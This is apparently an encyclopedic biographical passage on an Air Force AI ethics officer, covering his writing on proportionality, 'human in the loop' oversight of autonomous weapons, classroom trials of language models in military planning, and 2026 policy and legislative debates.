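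Faulty intelligence can do as much harm as a stray bomb. In 1998, when President Clinton ordered the cruise missile strike that missed bin Laden, he also ordered one on a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that officials suspected of developing nerve gas. People still dispute whether the plant was doing so. Clinton removed a third target, a tannery that bin Laden owned, because he saw little point in killing uninvolved people there without doing bin Laden much harm. Chapa took this to be a judgement about proportionality. The missiles hit both of the remaining targets, so any error was in what the planners believed about those targets.

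Deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, adds another source of error. Engineers train a neural network on many examples, and it applies the patterns it finds to new data. It can find patterns that people miss, but it can also rely on ones that people would consider irrelevant. Chapa wrote that deep learning is statistical and not "deterministic like traditional software". This is slightly imprecise, because a trained network can be set to give the same answer to the same input every time. He also wrote that neither users nor developers can predict exactly what the answer will be, which is the practical difficulty.

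To remedy this, he proposed that engineers make the systems easier to understand, a subject he left to others, and that the military teach commanders how the systems work. Commanders can use a laser-guided missile well without understanding optics, but in his view practice alone would not teach them to foresee when a neural network will fail. They should know enough about its inner workings to tell when not to rely on it.

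It is hard to disagree with Chapa that a military should improve its commanders' evidence if it can, but it is less clear that a course on neural networks would do so. If the developers cannot predict what a system will produce, a commander with some training is unlikely to do better. Another remedy is testing. In Chapa's own example, commanders knew how far bombs strayed because people had dropped a great many and measured the results. The equivalent for AI would be an error rate measured in conditions like those of the mission. Chapa could fairly reply that a test result is only a guide to conditions that resemble the test, and that a commander who knows how much a network depends on its training data is more likely to notice when conditions differ. Commanders probably need both the test results and that knowledge, which they could acquire without studying much computer science. Chapa discussed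 proportionality again, this time in relation to autonomous weapons, in a 2024 talk published by Providence (2025).

### "Arm-in-arm"

In April 2024 Airman Magazine filmed Chapa for a five-minute video, Prince's *Responsible AI Development* (2024). He said that the American military behaves ethically, and that its ethics and innovation sides are "working arm-in-arm trying to solve the same problems".

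This is partly true. Software that mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher is both an ethical and an engineering failure, and both sides want to fix it. Their interests diverge when a safeguard, such as another two months of testing, would delay a system that commanders want now. Nobody has published an independent assessment of Chapa's office, so there is no outside account of what happened in such cases while he was there.

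Pentagon leaders have since taken a different view of the relationship. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued a new AI strategy in a memo of 9 January 2026. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy required officials to eliminate "blockers", including "responsible AI" and ethical considerations. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", the department ruled out models with ideological "tuning" and required contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use".

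The Department of the Air Force (2026) followed in April with its own strategy. Its three guiding principles are to prefer vendors who permit any lawful use, to develop AI quickly and in small steps, and to keep data and systems sound and secure. The strategy does not include the five principles of 2020. The department's Data and AI Board is to shift from risk management to "aggressive barrier removal", and officials can refer obstacles to a Pentagon board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Because the 2020 principles are policy, that board could presumably waive requirements based only on them.

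The Air Force has kept some safeguards. Testers must still assess safety according to a mission's risk, and the strategy lists awareness of unintended bias among the skills AI staff need. Documents from a later administration cannot show how colleagues treated Chapa in 2024. But an adviser who cannot delay a project has influence only while his superiors want his advice, and by 2026 the department's leaders were describing much of what Chapa had advised on as an obstacle.

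### Departure and successor

Chapa had left the post by then, though no source gives the date. He still held it when Airman Magazine filmed him on 1 April 2024, and he was teaching at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College by the end of that year. Marine Corps University also lists him as a former Defense Department liaison to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private think tank on technology and national competition founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The university gives no dates for that job. If he took it after the ethics post, he could have held it for only a few months before he began teaching, unless the jobs overlapped.

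Chapa left during a year of leadership changes in the office. Eileen Vidrine, the chief data and AI officer, retired in March 2024, Donelson filled in, and the department named a permanent replacement that October, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force names Susan Davenport new chief data and AI officer* (2024). Air University Press calls Chapa the department's "first" AI ethics officer, but no source names a successor, and he may have been the only one. An organisation chart from the CDAO (2025) shows that the Pentagon-wide AI office still had a Responsible AI unit in February 2025. The Air Force's 2026 strategy assigns governance to the chief data and AI officer, the Data and AI Board and a centre of excellence, and does not mention an ethics post. The department has probably left the job vacant or abolished it, but it has not announced either.

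Education has fared better. On 8 May 2026 the Air Force's senior enlisted leader, David Wolfe, announced a programme to give every airman basic AI literacy, according to Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force Launches AI Training Program for All Airmen* (2026). The April strategy calls for training personnel to monitor and evaluate AI as well as use it, which is close to what Chapa wanted for commanders. Neither the strategy nor the report credits him, and the Air Force has its own reasons to teach people to use AI, since it wants AI everywhere. His proposal was more demanding because he wanted commanders to learn when not to use it.

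## Teaching Marines, retirement and work as a civilian scholar

By the end of 2024, Chapa was on the faculty of the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in Quantico, Virginia, which prepares mid-career officers for higher command and staff jobs. He no longer held the ethics post but kept writing about military AI. That autumn he argued against a phrase that Pentagon officials often used to reassure people worried about autonomous weapons.

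### "Human in the loop"

A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must act before it completes some step, such as firing. Air University Press lists a September 2024 essay by Chapa titled "Please Stop Saying 'Human In-The-Loop'". Two months later he argued against the phrase in *Providence*, a magazine on Christianity and foreign policy. He wrote in *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons is Necessary* (2024) that he had lost count of the conferences at which an official had promised that department policy would always keep a human in the loop. The department had never had such a policy, except for nuclear weapons.

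The actual rule is in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets on their own once activated. Their designers must ensure that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate". Instead, senior officials review each weapon twice, before formal development and again before the forces receive it. Chapa names the reviewers as the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Whoever authorises or uses the weapon must still obey the law of war.

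The original directive let officials approve weapons that could kill without a human making the decision, and even waive the senior review in an urgent military need. Gubrud (2015) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many people had misread the review as a moratorium, and that *Wired* had told its readers a human would always decide when a robot kills. A later article in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, quotes Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, as saying that there is "always a human responsible for the use of force", and then describes a human in the loop as current policy. Her statement doesn't imply that a human must be in the loop, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that chose its own target.

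Chapa thought the phrase was ambiguous because people rarely say which loop they mean. His example was the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A fighter pilot finds another aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and fires. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the target and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop if it includes the decision to fire, but no human is in the loop if it covers only the missile's calculation of its course.

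This is a good reason to define the loop, but a weaker reason to drop the phrase. The directive's definition already identifies the most important decision, selecting a target, and the AMRAAM's pilot makes that decision. The nuclear exception shows that the loop can be defined. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

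Chapa also thought the phrase led people to start with a task for the machine and then look for somewhere to put the person. He thought they should start with the person's task and ask where a machine could help. He had argued this at greater length with several co-authors, probably in a 2021 book chapter on combining people and machines in combat.

In the law journal article *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) also rejects the phrase and urges the department to stop judging AI by where a human stands in relation to a decision. DiNapoli asks instead how, and how far, people keep control of the whole process, and calls for "meaningful human control". This is a stricter standard than the directive's, which Chapa was content with in 2024.

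### How much oversight is enough?

Chapa did not specify a fixed amount of oversight in the article. He came closer in his 2024 talk at a conference that Providence organised, where he asked whether an autonomous weapon could satisfy the just war requirements of discrimination, necessity and proportionality. Discrimination means attacking combatants and never civilians, and necessity means using the least harmful way of achieving the aim. He considered discrimination and proportionality in three kinds of battle.

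| Target | Can a machine tell it from a civilian object? | Is the attack likely to harm civilians nearby? |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy aircraft | Yes; American crews have identified aircraft beyond visual range for decades | Very unlikely |
| Enemy ships | Usually, but not if the enemy uses fishing boats for military purposes | Unlikely, except in places such as harbours |
| A tank on land | Possibly, but buildings, railways and terrain clutter the picture | It depends; the tank may be beside a school or many miles from anyone |

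He answered that the right amount of human judgement depends on the setting and the enemy. He thought Western states should first develop and test autonomous weapons where discrimination and proportionality are easiest to satisfy. In his view, planners who expect the enemy to use fishing boats should put that problem "on the shelf" for people to solve, and let machines distinguish an aircraft carrier from a cruise ship.

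The air case may be less settled than he suggested, because civilians fly near wars and one misidentification can kill hundreds of them. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed 290 people. People made that mistake, though, and a better machine might have prevented it.

Chapa was most worried about necessity. Supporters of autonomous weapons say that the United States needs them to deter China, and he asked what would then stop commanders from using them in small wars in the Middle East or Africa. He wanted the government to have the self-discipline to use the weapons only where it had said they were necessary. The history of his own aircraft, the Predator, supports the worry, since it began as an unarmed surveillance aircraft. But he had moved between two kinds of necessity, whether a country needs to buy a weapon and whether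 a particular attack is the least harmful option. If an autonomous weapon bought to deter China would kill fewer civilians in Africa than the alternative, his own principle would favour using it there.

When a student asked what such weapons would do to the people who used them, Chapa said that nobody knew. In about 2010 Philip Alston, a United Nations investigator, had warned of a "PlayStation mentality" among drone crews. Chapa said that later studies had found that drone crews and crews of ordinary aircraft had the same rates of high risk for post-traumatic stress. He suspected that autonomy might be different because it moves a person further back in the chain of causes, which is different from physical distance. He called this the "Ender's Game problem", after a novel in which a boy wins a real war that he believes is a simulation. He took no firm view, but he did not want the military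 to wait ten years before studying the problem.

His earlier idea of phronetic distance, which depends on how late in an attack someone can still apply judgement, strengthens the concern. By that measure, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon and cannot recall it is more like the naval officer who fired cruise missiles at bin Laden than like a Reaper crew. Chapa did not make this comparison in the talk.

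### The case for a required human decision

On 17 July 2026, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in Congress. It would bar the American military from using an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon to kill deliberately unless there is "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop". They gave their reasons in a press release, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

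Beyer argued that machines cannot understand morality or the value of a life, and that nobody can hold them accountable for mistakes or war crimes. Jacobs feared civilian deaths, attacks on friendly troops and unintended escalation. Naveed Shah, an Iraq veteran who speaks for the campaign group Common Defense, said he knew the moral responsibility of taking a life in combat and that people must never hand that responsibility to machines.

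Some of the best evidence for their side comes from Chapa's own interviews. Lieutenant Clifton, the Reaper pilot, objected to strikes he believed were legal. A machine that correctly applied the law would have had no reason to object. If a person must decide on each lethal strike, at least that person can refuse.

Chapa could reply that his crews were fighting on land, where he too saw the greatest need for people, and that a person's conscience would prevent fewer wrongs when one warship attacks another on the open sea. On accountability, he could point out that the directive leaves commanders responsible for the weapons they use. But he had written in his article on proportionality that neither users nor developers can predict exactly what a neural network will do. It is hard to blame a commander for an error that no one could have foreseen, and requiring a human decision at least identifies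 someone who looked at the target and chose to attack it.

The two positions are closer in wording than the argument suggests. Under the sponsors' summary, commanders must retain "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is the directive's own phrase, and "oversight *or* a human decision-maker" may not require a human decision on every strike. The larger difference is legal force. Chapa was relying on the government to restrain itself. A law would be a firmer restraint, because the department can rewrite a directive and by 2026 had a board that could waive requirements not set by statute.

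Neither a law nor a directive can ensure that the person judges well. Sofia Guerra of Win Without War, which supports the bill, warned of "rubber-stamp approvals". Chapa's complaint about the phrase "in the loop" is strong in such cases, because an officer who approves a long list of targets at a few seconds each is in the loop but hardly deciding anything.

### Language models in the classroom

At Quantico, Chapa could watch officers use AI for planning. The college ran five planning exercises in the 2024–2025 academic year, and in four of them it gave a small number of students access to a large language model. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) drew lessons from the results. Sofia Cantu, an Army air defence officer, had graduated from the college and written her thesis on AI systems that support military decisions. Chapa and Cantu describe the tool as "model-agnostic",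 meaning it was not tied to one underlying model, but they do not name it or its maker.

The students were practising the joint planning process, the standard method American staffs use to turn a mission into a plan. A team of officers from different fields analyses the mission, develops possible courses of action, compares them and recommends one to the commander. Chapa and Cantu relied on surveys of the students and on the vendor's record of how often they used the tool.

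Students used it most early in mission analysis, when a team is trying to produce as many ideas as possible, and less when they had to narrow those ideas down. Those who kept using it reported better answers later on, though Chapa and Cantu thought this might be because the most persistent students were the ones who kept using it.

They also preferred to use it outside their own fields. An Army artillery officer was much more eager to use it when an exercise made him a supply or information planner, because he expected it to handle the basics of an unfamiliar job better than the advanced parts of his own. In the final and largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialties, saw little need for the tool and often found its answers redundant.

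Many began with enthusiasm and became frustrated when they could not get useful work out of the model. Others simply asked the person next to them. Chapa and Cantu concluded that a planning team has to change its structure to benefit from AI. They recommended ready-made prompts, training, coaching by more experienced colleagues, and fixed points at which the team must compare its work with the model's.

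The artillery officer's habit is understandable but risky, because he was most willing to use the model where he was least able to notice its mistakes. Chapa had argued a few years earlier that commanders must know when *not* to rely on AI. The required comparisons would help with that only if someone on the team knew the subject. The preference may fade, because language models have become far more capable since that academic year.

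The exercises also did not show that the model improved anyone's plan. The college judged success by whether students "wrestled with a new tool" and began to see what it might add. That is a reasonable aim for a school but a weak reason to make AI a compulsory step. An Army trial had a more concrete result. According to an account from West Point's Modern War Institute, a brigade using AI tools at a combat training centre wrote three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each, faster than most brigade staffs manage. Its organisers cared less about the speed than about the time it gave the commander and staff to think. But an order written quickly can still be bad, and planners would need to compare teams with and without AI to learn whether the plans got better.

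### *AI for the Rest of Us*

Chapa's second book, *AI For The Rest of Us*, is a 220-page introduction to AI that Air University Press published in 2026. Soldiers call the uncertainty in which commanders have to act the "fog of war", and people usually attribute it to too little information. Chapa (2026) expects cheap sensors to create another kind by producing too much, and compares it to the mist that rises from a waterfall: "It is the torrent that creates the fog." A commander may have more video, signals and reports than any staff can look at, and the one that matters may be among them.

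AI could help by combining the data and finding patterns in it. Chapa calls it "only a potential solution", because careless use of machine learning can produce overconfidence and unintended consequences. For example, a system might reduce a thousand reports to a single map. The map is clearer than the reports, but it may be wrong, and the commander can no longer see what the software left out. He may be less aware of his uncertainty than he was when he had only the reports.

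Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, has a similar worry. In a March 2026 interview for ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he says generals who trust their dashboards too much are a greater risk than killer drones. If he and Chapa are right, a law that covers only the moment of firing would miss much of the problem, because the person who decides may be relying on false information.

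### Retirement and the fellowship

Chapa's last known Air Force post was in the Chief of Staff's Strategic Studies Group, which works for the service's most senior general. He still described himself as a faculty member in October 2025, so he probably joined the group after that. No public source describes his work there.

He retired on 1 October 2026, but by mid-September he was already a research fellow at the University of Massachusetts Boston. The notice for a congressional hearing on 16 September, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, gives that as his position. Neither the university nor the commission has published a start date for the fellowship. Officers often save up leave for the end of their service and may start a civilian job while using it, which would explain the overlap. Prosthetic Gods, the podcast of his colleagues James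 Hughes and Nir Eisikovits, later welcomed him as "our new postdoctoral colleague".

The university's Applied Ethics Center runs three postdoctoral fellowships on AI and society with the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The center's *The Ethics of Emerging Technologies* lists their subjects as the future of work, brain-machine interfaces, and social and international conflict. Chapa's work fits the last subject best, but the center does not specify which fellowship he holds.

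### Testimony and journalism

The Lantos Commission, a bipartisan human rights body in the House of Representatives, asked its witnesses about autonomous weapons and "decision support" systems, which advise people on targets. It also asked whether existing law was enough to deal with them. Chapa was one of five who submitted written testimony. The others came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Institute for Innovative Governance. The commission added to the record a *New York Times* report from August on a drone that had killed three Ukrainians while guided by AI alone.

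Witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, Oliverio reported for Military Times in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Their warning challenges the view that a human in the loop is a sufficient safeguard, whether or not one supports autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch, which sent Deborah Brown to the hearing, had stated its concerns that June in a briefing for talks at the United Nations. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) objects to the spread of AI into decisions on whom to target, how much force to use and how to weigh harm to civilians. The organisation has campaigned for more than a decade to keep meaningful human control over such decisions. In his 2024 talk, Chapa was willing to let machines do some of this work, at least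 in the air and at sea.

He had also begun to write regularly for *The Dispatch*, an American political magazine. The Applied Ethics Center lists six essays from June to October 2026, five of them published before he retired. They include "Artificial Intelligence. Real War." and "Honor at Crappy's". He also writes a weekly newsletter, *Views Expressed*.

"The Future of Warfare Is Autonomous" came out on 14 July, three days before the sponsors announced their bill. It discusses *Lethal Autonomy*, a book by Frank Kendall, who was secretary of the Air Force while Chapa was its ethics officer. In the passage that Post Hill Press reproduces, Chapa writes that AI offers faster decisions and less risk to the people who operate weapons. He adds that the field of AI ethics grew out of the unintended consequences of statistical systems, and that the same kinds of error could have grave consequences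 in war. He thought Kendall was as qualified as anyone to advise the Pentagon on adapting. Kendall knew the department, but he had also run one of the services that buy these weapons, so readers might want a second opinion from someone who had not.

In October, Chapa spoke at the University of Pennsylvania on "The Fact-Value Distinction in Autonomous Targeting". The distinction separates questions of fact, such as how many people are in a building, from questions of value, such as whether an objective is worth their deaths. On 26 October, NPR's *All Things Considered* quoted him in a report on the American military's progress with autonomous weapons.
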